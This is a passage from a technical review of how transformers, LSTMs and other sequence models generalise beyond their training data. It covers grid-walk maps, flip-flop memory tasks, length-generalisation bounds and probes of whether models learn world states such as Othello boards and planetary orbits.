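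To test whether the model relies on this map, Baumgartner and colleagues had it complete loops, such as north, west, south and east, by naming the place where the walk began. At the input to a chosen layer, they set the activations of every direction word except the last to zero, leaving the place names intact. For loops of 4 to 12 moves, accuracy was near zero when they did this in early layers and 100% from layer 8 onwards. By layer 8, the model no longer needed the earlier directions, presumably because it had already combined them into positions. A separate shortcut handles the simplest loop, one step out and one step back, within the first two layers.

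When Baumgartner and colleagues erased the directions in the shortest-path models, accuracy rose gradually as the erasure moved to later layers. Both models still depended on the list of directions throughout the network. The researchers infer that these models keep recalculating positions from the path instead of using a finished map. The tour model gives nearly identical activations to places that mirror each other across the middle of the grid. This may work for its highly regular tours, but it loses information about where a place is.

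The evidence for a map is stronger than the evidence against one. The foraging model had to name one place, while the other two models had to produce whole paths, including directions. A model with a good map might still look up directions in the walk it had read, so erasing those directions would reduce its accuracy. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained the mechanism behind the shortest-path models' failures.

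### Data as a selector of algorithms

These results suggest that training data can determine which algorithm a model learns. A coverage bound does not describe this effect. For a walk that crosses all five columns of a 5 × 5 grid, the density ratio is infinite for both the foraging model and the tour model, so the bound places no limit on either model's error rate. Yet one model succeeds and the other usually fails.

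However, the grid experiment doesn't show that the routes alone made the difference, because the models also had different tasks and amounts of training. The foraging model learned from every step of a 120-step walk, while the others learned only from the answer, which contains about four places on average. The batch sizes and number of passes over the data imply that the foraging model received about 125,000 updates and the tour model about 47,000.

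Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, prove a similar result in a setting where only the data change. A special trigger token appears twice in a sequence, and the model must repeat whatever followed it the first time. In training, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger, ℓ, always equals the number between the first answer and the second trigger. If ℓ is 5, the answer is at position 7 and the second trigger at position 13. Two algorithms therefore fit the training data perfectly:

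- The positional shortcut copies the token halfway back, at position (13 + 1)/2 = 7 in this example.
- The induction head finds the earlier trigger and copies the token after it.

Only the induction head works when the two gaps differ, as they do in the test sequences. Which algorithm the model learns depends on how varied ℓ is in training, measured by the ratio

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ),

where q_ℓ is the probability of each length. If ℓ is always 5, R is 1. If ℓ is equally likely to be any whole number from 5 to 14, R is about 0.17. Kawata and colleagues prove that the model learns to generalise when R is below a threshold and fails on some test sequences when R is above a slightly different one. Both thresholds shrink in proportion to one over the number of possible triggers, so more triggers require more variety.

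No training sequence has unequal gaps, however varied ℓ is, so the density ratio for the test sequences is infinite on both sides of the threshold. Class-relative coverage is infinite too, because the shortcut has no training error but fails on the test sequences. R predicts the outcome without measuring how well training covers the test inputs. The proof applies to a one-layer transformer after a single large update to each of its two weight matrices, but Kawata and colleagues observed a similar transition with ordinary training.

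Labelling the training routes can also change the result without adding new places or moves. Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026), in *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data*, trained transformers on routes through a 20 × 20 grid in which some cells carry a penalty. In most of the routes, a novice ignored the penalties until an expert took over. When only 500 of the 100,000 routes were purely expert, the models almost never found the best route past the penalised cells. When labels marked the novice and expert parts of each route, models prompted with the expert label found it 30% of the time, but they failed completely without that prompt.

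A model can learn a map even when its training walks have a goal. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), small transformers trained on random walks that had to end at a fixed point after 20 steps. They developed a linear code for position and elapsed time immediately after the first attention block, and the code was nearly the same when the walks had two possible endpoints or had to avoid obstacles. These walks still wander, since every path of the right length is equally likely. Shortest paths may therefore produce poor maps more because they lack exploration than because they have a goal. Models trained on shortest paths can still learn direction. Although both taxi models trained on shortest paths had poor maps, Beckmann and colleagues could steer them towards a chosen compass bearing with errors of 23° to 26°, compared with 18° for the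 large random-walk model.

### Better generalisation with the same procedure

Fine-tuning on random walks raised the tour model's success on edge-to-edge paths from 3.6% to 78%, but the fine-tuned model depended on direction words in the same way as before. If its procedure really was unchanged, the improvement can't be explained by learning a new algorithm. The label "path-dependent" is also a poor guide to how often a procedure will fail, since it describes both models and their success rates differ by a factor of more than 20.

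The improvement fits the intuition behind coverage, because random walks vary in length and revisit places, as many test walks do. But the usual bounds don't explain it, because the density ratio was still infinite after fine-tuning. No walk on a 4 × 4 grid contains the four moves in one direction that these paths require.

The fine-tuned model also has limits. It averaged 42.2% on 5 × 5 grids and 17.4% on 6 × 6 grids. On paths of seven or eight moves, longer than any shortest path on the original grid, it succeeded 28.6% of the time. Part of its improvement may come from extra training, because the tour model had trained for 12 passes and fine-tuning added 20 more over the new data. Training the tour model for equally long on more tours would separate the effect of extra training from that of the new data.

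### A disc that no walk enters

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models*, tested what a model learns about an area missing from its training data. They rendered 100 first-person walks of 500 steps each through a 3D reconstruction of a real city block. None of the walks entered a disc whose radius was one-seventh the extent of the walkable area.

In Ren and colleagues' models, an encoder turns each image into a vector, called its latent representation, and a predictor uses recent vectors and the next action to predict the next image's vector, rather than a token. The models never receive the walker's location. After training, the researchers fitted a linear readout of position to 6,000 images from the training walks, then applied it to new walks and to the disc.

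An encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same vector, so each training objective has to prevent this. Stop-gradient treats the target vector as fixed during each update. VICReg and SIGReg-BN constrain the overall distribution of the vectors. SVReg only requires the vectors to vary enough in every direction. Slow SVReg also encourages part of each vector to change slowly and makes the predictor copy the current vector by default. Straightening penalises sharp bends in the path the vectors follow. The table gives the average position error in metres.

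| Training objective | New walks outside the disc | Inside the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Slow SVReg | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Stop-gradient | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| SIGReg-BN | 2.1 | 11.9 |
| SVReg | 5.4 | 12.2 |
| Stop-gradient with straightening | 9.1 | 14.5 |
| VICReg | 12.5 | 21.3 |
| Untrained encoder | 25.9 | 41.2 |

Every trained model does better inside the disc than the untrained encoder, so the models learn something that extends beyond the walked streets. But all of them are less accurate inside the disc than outside it. The error inside the disc varies by a factor of more than three between objectives, even though the training walks are the same. Accuracy outside the disc doesn't fully predict accuracy inside it, since SIGReg-BN is more accurate than stop-gradient on new walks but less accurate in the disc.

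Even an error of 6.3 metres may not be very precise. If a model's representation showed only that it was somewhere in the disc, always guessing the centre would give an average error of half the disc's radius on a path straight across. An error of 6.3 metres is smaller than that only if the walkable area is more than about 88 metres across. Always guessing the scene's average position gives an error of 28 metres, which suggests that the area is roughly 88 metres across. If so, Slow SVReg does about as well as guessing the disc's centre, and the other objectives do worse.

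With Slow SVReg, the map's position error fell about tenfold as the number of training walks rose from 2 to 100. Ren and colleagues don't break this error down by area, so the result doesn't show that more walks around a gap improve the estimates inside it. The disc test also covers only one scene, with three training runs per objective.

Images make a gap like this easier to bridge than tokens do. A camera outside the disc can often see the buildings and streets that are visible from inside it, so images can show parts of an area that was never visited. Neighbouring positions also produce similar images, whereas an arbitrary place name contains no information about the places around it.

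The results also concern errors in the location estimated by the readout, which are different from illegal moves. The models don't assign probabilities to legal and illegal turns. Even a guarantee on their training loss would not ensure a good location estimate, because that loss compares predictions with vectors that the model itself produces. Ren and colleagues prove in a linear example that an encoder can produce vectors with healthy-looking variation while recording only noise.

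### Nearby places in token-based models

A token-based model can place an unvisited location on its map if the training data connect that location to known ones. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on a simulated city 100 km wide with 1,024 named places. The model first learned distances and directions between pairs of places, then shortest routes. The researchers kept the same 200 places out of all the training routes, then asked the model for routes between those places.

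On average, the model's routes started 5.3 km from the correct start and ended 10.2 km from the correct destination, compared with about 50 km for a model that hadn't learned the distances and directions. About 95% of its road choices were legal, but none of its routes exactly matched the shortest path, so learning roughly where places were was not enough to learn which roads led to them. When training also included routes between the 200 places and other places, but still none between two of the 200, 83.6% matched exactly.

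How widely a model can use a new place can depend on the task that introduces it. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) pretrained a transformer on seven geometric tasks about real cities, then added 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic. After fine-tuning on 100,000 examples of the angle task that included the new cities, the model could also use them in the other tasks. After fine-tuning on the same number of distance examples instead, it could use them only for distances.

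Coverage of a place's surroundings may not help a model plan routes from that place if no training route connects the two. Yu and colleagues also tested routes that began in high-penalty cells, which expert routes avoid even when they pass nearby. Models trained only on expert routes failed to produce valid paths from these cells. Models trained on corrected novice routes often succeeded. None of those training routes started in the cells, but they showed how to leave after entering by mistake.

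Nearby coverage can therefore make up for missing coverage when the surroundings determine the answer and the training data let the model connect the two. Location often meets the first condition because it changes gradually from one place to the next, but legal turns in an irregular city do not meet it. A model that had learned every street around an omitted part of Manhattan might work out roughly where an intersection inside it was, but could not know which of the intersection's streets were one-way.

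## A one-bit memory task: same data, different architectures

Density ratios can't explain a difference in errors between two networks trained on the same distribution and tested on the same data. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) compared networks this way on a task whose hidden state is a single bit.

### The flip-flop task

A flip-flop sequence alternates between instructions and bits. "Write" stores the bit that follows it. "Ignore" leaves the stored bit unchanged, whatever bit comes next. "Read" must be followed by the stored bit. After the sequence "write 1, ignore 0, write 0, ignore 1, read", the only correct next token is 0.

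Each sequence has 256 instructions, or 512 tokens. The first instruction is always a write and the last is always a read. The other 254 are random, and in training 80% of them are ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads. Liu and colleagues scored the models only on the bits after reads, because the other bits are random.

They also tested the models on two other mixtures. In the sparse test, 98% of the random instructions are ignores, so a read often comes long after the last write. In the dense test, only 10% are ignores, and a typical sequence contains about 115 writes instead of the usual 26.

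The main transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters, and learned from 160,000 sequences. Apart from a few failed training runs, the transformers made no errors on 26,508 reads from ordinary sequences. On the sparse and dense tests, most of them made scattered errors. The error rate varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, and even between points in the same run. Liu and colleagues found no clear relationship between a transformer's size and its error rate.

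They compared the transformers with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that updates one internal memory after every token and can't look back at earlier tokens. The LSTM had one layer and 133,000 parameters, and was trained on only 8,000 sequences. It made no errors on either test in any of 100 runs. The sparse test contains 353,875 reads, so each LSTM's true error rate there is very likely below 0.001%.

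### Four ways to measure the same shift

The most extreme sparse sequence has one write, 254 ignores and one read. The random bits are equally likely in training and testing, so they cancel in the density ratio, which is (0.98/0.8)²⁵⁴, or about 2.4 × 10²². About 0.6% of sparse sequences have this form, but a training sequence has it with probability about 2 × 10⁻²⁵.

The table gives the largest density ratio for the final read of a sequence, depending on what coverage is measured over.

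| Coverage measured over | Sparse test | Dense test |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 2.4 × 10²² | 8 × 10¹⁶⁵ |
| Number of writes | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁶⁵ |
| Instructions since the last write | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 4.5 |
| Stored bit | 1 | 1 |

The history bound is uninformative, even setting aside the most extreme sequences. If a model misread the final bit of one training sequence in 10,000, the bound would not limit its error rate on sequences with a ratio above 10,000. A sparse sequence has a ratio below 10,000 only if at least 17 of its 254 random instructions are not ignores. The average is about five, and fewer than one sparse sequence in 10,000 has at least 17.

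The state bound predicts success on both tests. The stored bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in training and in both tests, so a model whose answers depended only on that bit would make no more errors on the tests than in training. The LSTM behaves this way and most of the transformers do not, but the bound does not explain the difference.

The two middle rows are more useful, because a network might be sensitive to either quantity. Long gaps after a write are rare in training, which could explain errors on sparse sequences. They can't explain errors on dense sequences, where gaps are short and the ratio never exceeds 4.5. Those sequences instead have an unusual number of writes. Which row matters depends on how the network finds the stored bit.

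### Shortcuts

Unlike an LSTM, a six-layer transformer can't process 256 instructions one after another. In an earlier paper, *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) examined the shortcuts such networks can use instead. They define a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the sequence length.

A shortcut exists for every finite automaton. In the flip-flop task, each instruction is a function that sets the stored bit to 0, sets it to 1 or leaves it alone. A network can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 256 instructions take only eight rounds. Many automata have even shallower shortcuts. A transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can solve the flip-flop task exactly at any fixed length, so the transformers' errors don't come from a lack of capacity.

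The 2022 paper trained transformers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences from the training distribution. But a shortcut may compute something other than the state along the way. To decide whether a list of bits contains an odd number of 1s, a transformer can count the 1s with attention and then look up whether the count is odd. An LSTM can instead flip one bit of memory at each 1.

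Suppose the training lists contain 100 fair random bits, and 90% of the bits in the test lists are 1s. Odd and even totals are equally common in both, so the density ratio over states is 1. But a count of exactly 90 is about 10¹⁶ times as likely in the test as in training, so a network that looks up counts has had no chance to learn the right answer for it. In the experiments, the transformers' accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from one half, and they did worst on rare counts, while the LSTM made no errors. Liu and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is sensitive to how well the training data cover the intermediate quantities it uses. This is feature coverage, with features that the network learns during training.

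Attention creates similar problems in the flip-flop task, even though the task has no count to look up. It scores every earlier position and weights each one in proportion to e raised to its score. Suppose the latest write scores 3 points higher than each earlier write, which gives it about 20 times the weight of any one of them, and the model answers with whichever bit has the larger total weight. With 25 earlier writes, as in a typical training sequence, the model answers incorrectly only if at least 23 of them hold the wrong bit, which happens in about one in 100,000 sequences. With the 114 earlier writes of a typical dense sequence, 68 wrong bits are enough, and the model fails on about one in 40.

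Long gaps cause a different error. A model can favour the latest write over earlier ones by subtracting points for distance. If writes get a bonus of 10 points and each instruction of distance subtracts 0.1, a write more than 100 instructions back scores lower than a nearby ignore. Among reads late enough in a sequence to have a gap of 100 or more, only one in 38,000 has one in training, so the training loss barely penalises this rule. In the sparse test, 37% have one.

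These two examples are simplified, but Liu and colleagues propose both kinds of failure. They prove that attention with bounded weights must spread out as sequences get longer. In a one-layer model, they also found that attention focused on the correct write early in a long sequence but drifted to the wrong tokens later. They don't claim to have traced the six-layer models' errors to either cause.

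### Changing only the attention mechanism

If the errors come from how attention combines content and position, changing that part of the network should change which test the network fails. *TRA* (Opper, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared nine versions of a four-layer transformer on the flip-flop task. All nine scored 100% on ordinary sequences. The table shows the percentage of test sequences in which every answer was correct, averaged over four runs.

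| How the model handles position | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| No position information | 0.15 | 99.97 |
| A learned vector for each position | 27.4 | 90.6 |
| A learned bias for each distance | 41.2 | 70.5 |
| Ordered random labels | 12.6 | 86.9 |
| Rotary encoding | 100 | 72.8 |
| Rotary encoding with noise cancelling | 100 | 77.8 |
| A learned rate of forgetting | 100 | 93.4 |
| Positions that depend on content | 100 | 95.1 |
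| Threshold relative attention | 100 | 100 |

The model with no position information nearly passes the sparse test and fails the dense one. The model with rotary encoding, a common method that rotates vectors according to their distance apart, does the reverse. No measure of coverage computed only from the data can predict both results. The dense scores exaggerate the errors, because a dense sequence contains about 115 reads and a single mistake makes the whole sequence count as a failure. If mistakes are independent, an error rate of 5.5% per read is enough to produce the score of 0.15%.

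Opper and colleagues' threshold relative attention first discards tokens whose content is irrelevant, then measures distance only among those that remain. A write followed by 200 ignores is therefore still the nearest relevant token. *PaTH Attention* (2025) instead makes the attention between two tokens depend on the tokens between them. A one-layer model with this design misread 0.0001% of bits on the sparse test. The same model with rotary encoding misread 40.3%, close to guessing, but it also misread 6.9% on ordinary sequences, so unusual inputs are only part of its problem. Both successful designs are transformers, and neither needs an LSTM's token-by-token update.

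### Differences without a shift

Architectures can also differ in how much training data they need when the training and test distributions are identical. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how many training sequences a network needs to learn to add numbers modulo m. In one version, the network outputs the running total after each number. For sums modulo 5 and lengths up to 20, a six-layer transformer needed about 2 million sequences and an LSTM needed 80. The density ratio is 1 everywhere, so coverage can't explain the difference.

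The LSTM's advantage depends on the format. When the networks had to read the whole list before writing out the running totals, the transformer needed 1,700 sequences and the LSTM 68,100. The transformer can look back at the list and at its own earlier outputs, whereas the LSTM has to remember the list.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether learning one length helps with others. They divided the total data needed to train a separate model for each length by the data needed to train one model for all lengths. A ratio above 1 means that the single model reuses what it learns across lengths. For the transformer, the ratio was about 1 or lower in every format, and as low as 0.28, so training separate models could take less data than training one. The LSTM's ratio was well above 1 in the formats that suited it. The models that shared more between lengths were also the ones that worked on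 lengths missing from training.

Transformers don't all learn the same solution either. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studied models trained to track permutations and found signs of one parallel algorithm in some and a different one, which uses parity, in others. According to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), transformers often look up what they need in the earlier text instead of tracking the state.

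Recurrence helps on many of these tasks, but it isn't enough. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues added a state that passes from one token to the next, and accuracy on a permutation task at eight times the training length rose from below 1% to 97%. Yet in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), one standard recurrent network worked up to length 1,000 in all six settings, while a linear one failed completely in four. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), Siems, Grazzi and colleagues found that linear recurrent networks could follow variables through computer code where transformers failed, but could do worse than nonlinear ones when some of the operations were hidden. Another remedy is to have a transformer write out each intermediate state, without changing its design. In *Finite State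 Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025), transformers that did this tracked the state perfectly on familiar inputs and did well on unfamiliar ones.

### What adding rare sequences achieves

Another result from Liu and colleagues strongly supports the coverage account. When they trained the six-layer transformer on an equal mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense sequences, its errors fell far more than with any other change. They found no errors in 6 of 25 runs. Using more ordinary data, more training steps or a larger network gave improvements orders of magnitude smaller, and often reduced errors on one test while increasing them on the other.

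Every sparse or dense sequence is at least a third as likely in the training mixture as in its own test, so no density ratio exceeds 3. For any architecture, the bound limits the share of test sequences with an error to at most three times the share in training. The largest ratio for the sparse test has dropped from 2.4 × 10²² to 3, and the errors have nearly disappeared.

But 19 of the 25 transformers still made errors, while the LSTM made none even without the added data. Dropout, a standard technique that here meant randomly switching off half of the embedding values during training, lowered the transformers' error rate on sparse sequences about a hundredfold without improving the data's coverage. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers, and the added sequences were the only change they found that could eliminate the errors entirely.

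### When longer inputs are safe

Inputs longer than any in training are the extreme case of poor history coverage, as with the chess models that failed after move 150. Every density ratio is infinite for these inputs, yet some transformers handle them. Researchers have recently proposed several theories of when this happens.

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) proves that a transformer will succeed on long inputs if its internal behaviour on them can be simulated by its behaviour on shorter ones from training. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and Brandfonbrener, 2025) proves a similar result for an idealised transformer when each token depends on a small, fixed number of earlier ones. The flip-flop task meets that condition only partly, because the answer copies a single earlier bit,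 but every later instruction helps to determine which bit that is. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) summarises a third result, that an idealised learner is guaranteed to generalise to longer inputs for exactly those tasks that can be written in C-RASP, a small programming language.

All three conditions concern both what the network computes and which sequences it has seen. *Extrapolation by Association* (Cai, Lee and Schwarzschild, 2025) reports an experiment that fits this view. Training on long examples of a related task helped transformers handle long inputs on a task they had seen only in short form. The effect was stronger when the two tasks used the same attention heads, so the related task may have trained those heads on the missing lengths.

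*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) comes closest to a class-relative coverage bound. Its result applies to transformers with limited numerical precision and no position information. If such a model disagrees with the correct one on at most a fraction ε of random strings up to length K, it disagrees on less than 3ε of random strings up to any greater length, even though the density ratio is infinite.

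The proof builds an automaton that runs both models and records whether they have disagreed. This automaton never returns to a state it has left, so it can change state at most C times. If K is large enough, nearly all random strings of length K bring it to its final state, so making the strings longer changes little. With two symbols, C = 20 and ε = 1%, a training length of 78 is enough.

For real networks, C is far larger. Henry and colleagues give formulas for C that grow exponentially with the architecture's dimensions. They also prove that any such limit must grow at least in proportion to the number of values the arithmetic can represent, which is about 65,000 for 16-bit numbers. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) raises a similar concern, that even a learner that always finds the simplest matching rule may need impractically long training inputs.

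The theorem doesn't cover the flip-flop task, because the stored bit can go from 0 to 1 and back, and an automaton that never returns to an earlier state can't track it. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) suggests that transformers struggle with flip-flops because ordinary attention cannot locate the most recent write. The two-layer solution avoids this limit by using position information and a fixed length.

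### Class-relative coverage of trained networks

Class-relative coverage can in principle differ between a transformer and an LSTM trained on the same data, because they can represent different functions. Any trained network gives a lower limit on the coverage coefficient for its class. The one-layer rotary model in *PaTH Attention* got 6.9% of bits wrong on ordinary sequences and 40.3% wrong on sparse ones, so the coefficient for that class is at least about 6, the ratio of the two error rates.

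The LSTM's coefficient is also large, however. By counting instructions, an LSTM could compute a function that returns the stored bit unless 100 or more instructions have passed since the last write, in which case it guesses. On the final read, this function is wrong in about one in 75,000 training sequences but in 18% of sparse ones, so the coefficient for LSTMs is at least about 13,800. None of the 100 LSTMs learned anything like this function. The architectures differ in which functions they learn in training, and the coefficient doesn't depend on that.

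The factor of 3 that Henry and colleagues prove is a worst case over a class of models, so it isn't a measurement of this kind. The 2022 paper on shortcuts notes that classical generalisation bounds apply to its transformers but are too coarse to predict their behaviour. A researcher could instead estimate the coefficient for the functions that training finds, by training many copies of a network and taking the largest ratio of test error to training error. Networks with no observed errors in training would need very large test sets, since their ratio is otherwise undefined.

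The researcher could make a prediction by measuring the ratios under a milder shift, such as 90% ignores, and using them to forecast each architecture's error rate at 98%. Estimating the ratios on the sparse test itself would only restate its results.

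## A five-position line and planetary orbits: full coverage and the wrong state

In most of the cases so far, the test inputs were unusual. In one experiment from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), however, the test histories came from the training distribution and the hidden state had only five possible values. Vafa and colleagues already knew that their models predicted the next token well. They wanted to find out whether the models would use the state when learning a new task.

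### The inductive bias probe

Their test, the inductive bias probe, examines how a model generalises from a few examples. When the number of states is finite, it works as follows:

1. Give each state a label of 0 or 1 by flipping a coin.
2. Draw 100 histories and label each one according to the state it leads to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples, then record its predictions for 2,000 histories.
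4. Repeat with new labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of histories across all the copies.

Let φ(x) be the state that history x leads to, and m_D(x) the prediction of the copy fine-tuned on dataset D. The two scores are

R-IB = Pr[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ],

D-IB = 1 − Pr[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ].

R-IB measures whether the model gives the same answer after histories that reach the same state, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes histories that reach different states. As with the compression and distinction tests, neither score means much alone.

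The labels are coin flips, so even a model that used the true state would give the same answer for half of the pairs from different states. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. If the rescaling is linear, an R-IB of 0.5 means the model gives the same answer for 75% of pairs from the same state.

### Five positions on a line

A walker starts at the left end of a row of five positions and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares this to a frog on a row of lily pads. Only moves off either end are illegal. The training data contain 10 million tokens from sequences of 100 random legal moves. Over a long random walk, the walker spends 2/13 of its steps at each end position and 3/13 at each of the others, so every position occurs well over a million times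 in the data.

After training, every model's top prediction was always legal. That is a weak test, since a model that always predicted "stay" would pass it. The table gives the probe scores for five architectures, each fine-tuned both from random weights ("untrained") and after next-token training ("trained"). Mamba and Mamba-2 are state-space models, which carry a fixed-size memory from token to token as recurrent networks do.

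| Model | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.742 | 0.677 |
| Mamba | 0.260 | 0.571 | 0.771 | 0.866 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.346 | 0.574 | 0.749 | 0.803 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 | 0.617 | 0.785 | 0.864 |
| LSTM | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.921 |

With linear rescaling, the trained transformer gave the same answer for 74% of pairs at the same position and 66% of pairs at different positions. The LSTM's figures were 89% and 54%. Both figures were 63% for the untrained transformer, so next-token training taught the transformer something about position, but little that it could use in a new task.

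Poor coverage can't explain this result. The fine-tuning examples come from the same kind of random walk as the test histories, and 100 examples include about 15 to 23 from each position. A learner that used position as its input would need only one example from each.

A transformer could predict legal moves perfectly and still do badly here, as a simplified calculation shows. The walker's position is always 1 plus the number of moves right minus the number left. A recurrent network can store this running total. A transformer can instead use attention to average the moves, counting right as 1, left as −1 and stay as 0. At position 3 this average is 0.1 after 20 moves and 0.02 after 100. It is also 0.02 at position 2 after 50 moves. A later layer can combine the average with the length of the history to work out the position and which moves are legal. But if fine-tuning relies on the average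 alone, the model will confuse some positions with each other, and its treatment of a position will sometimes depend on how long the history is. Nobody has checked whether the trained transformer works this way.

### Othello: little change on the probe, clear gains in transfer

Training on 20 million Othello games barely changed the transformer's R-IB, which went from 0.708 to 0.703. Its D-IB fell from 0.843 to 0.624, meaning the trained transformer more often gave the same answer for different boards.

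Other results in the same paper suggest that training taught the transformer something useful about the board. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on three questions that depend only on the board. Next-token training raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% on which colour has more discs, from 86% to 97% on whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and from 96.7% to 99.6% on a question about discs along the edges.

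The choice of test histories may explain part of the contradiction. In ordinary random games, two histories that reach the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a model could pass the probe using only which moves had occurred. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings that all contain the same ten moves in different orders, along with every shorter beginning of each. But each move adds a disc, so histories of different lengths always lead to different boards. A model that gave one random answer for each length, whatever the moves were, would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of at least 0.9. An untrained transformer that receives each token's position could score well by relying partly on length.

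The probe's link to transfer is also less clear than the published correlations suggest. Vafa and colleagues combine the two scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy on the three questions, but they leave out the signs. Recomputing the correlations from the published scores of all ten trained and untrained models gives the same magnitudes, but all three are negative. By this measure, models that did better on the probe transferred worse. Dividing R-IB by D-IB instead gives positive correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, so the sign depends on how one combines the scores.

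### Grouping states by their legal moves

If models don't generalise according to the state, they may use something simpler. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group states with the same legal next moves. On the line, this would merge the three middle positions, where all three moves are legal. In Othello, it would merge different boards that allow the same moves.

To test this, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. On the line, the transformer scored 0.626 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.710 for pairs with different ones. In Othello, it scored 0.458 and 0.625. In both tasks, all five architectures were worse at distinguishing states with the same legal moves. The taxi model shows a similar tendency, with overlapping features for intersections that have the same legal turns.

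However, this grouping explains only part of the failure. A model that grouped states only by their legal moves would have a D-IB of 0 on pairs with the same moves and 1 on other pairs. Its R-IB would be perfect, because each state has only one set of legal moves, so the transformer's R-IB of 0.483 on the line must have another cause. In Othello, the transformer's overall D-IB of 0.624 is almost the same as its D-IB of 0.625 on pairs of boards with different legal moves. This implies that only about 1% of the pairs had the same legal moves, so merging those boards cannot account for much of the shortfall.

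### Why prediction loss leaves the state open

Next-token loss is computed from a model's output, so two models that make identical predictions after every history have the same loss on any distribution, even if their activations represent the state differently. A coverage bound based on that loss therefore cannot be used to distinguish them.

Suppose one model of the line has a separate feature in its last layer for each of the five positions, while another has features only for "left end", "right end" and "in between". Both can predict the next move perfectly. In a new task, the correct answer is 1 at position 3 and 0 everywhere else. A linear readout can learn this exactly from the five-feature model. From the three-feature model, the best it can do is answer 0 everywhere, which is wrong about 23% of the time (3/13). More next-token data would not help, because the three-feature model's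 loss is already as low as possible. Fine-tuning the whole network might recover the exact position from earlier layers, but the new examples would have to teach it to do so.

The 23% error doesn't contradict the change-of-distribution inequality, because the new task has a different loss. A coverage bound for the new task would start from the error on the fine-tuning distribution. On the line, that distribution matches the test distribution, so the density ratio is again 1. This leaves open how many examples the learner needs, which depends on its representation. The probe therefore measures a quantity that coverage of the original task does not bound.

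Teoh and colleagues prove that a second training condition can close part of this gap. If a model's activations determine the probabilities of the next token, and the activations and the next token together determine the next activations, then the activations form a belief state. Ordinary next-token training enforces only the first condition. The three-feature model fails the second, because a move left from "in between" could lead to either the left end or another middle position. A belief state can still represent equivalent histories differently, since activations that stored the entire history would satisfy both conditions.

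A similar gap appears in agents that learn from rewards. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) examined an agent trained on 30 control tasks and found no correlation between its reward on a task and the accuracy of its internal predictions 30 steps ahead.

### Planetary orbits

The orbit experiment applies the probe to a continuous state. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded 1,000 positions from each. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999). The model's mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times lower than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

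In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the transformer on 100 small datasets whose labels were linear functions of this state. They compared the copies' predictions with those of an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

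They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force. With 1% of the true forces as labels, it predicted the force vectors for orbits in our solar system poorly. They then tested its predictions of the force's strength on a larger set of 10,000 simulated systems, using symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and star and r is the distance between them. From five samples of the transformer's predictions, the search returned five different laws, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered the true law from the oracle's predictions every time.

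Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples contain predictions from one fine-tuned network on one test set. The different formulas may show only that no short formula fits the network's predictions well.

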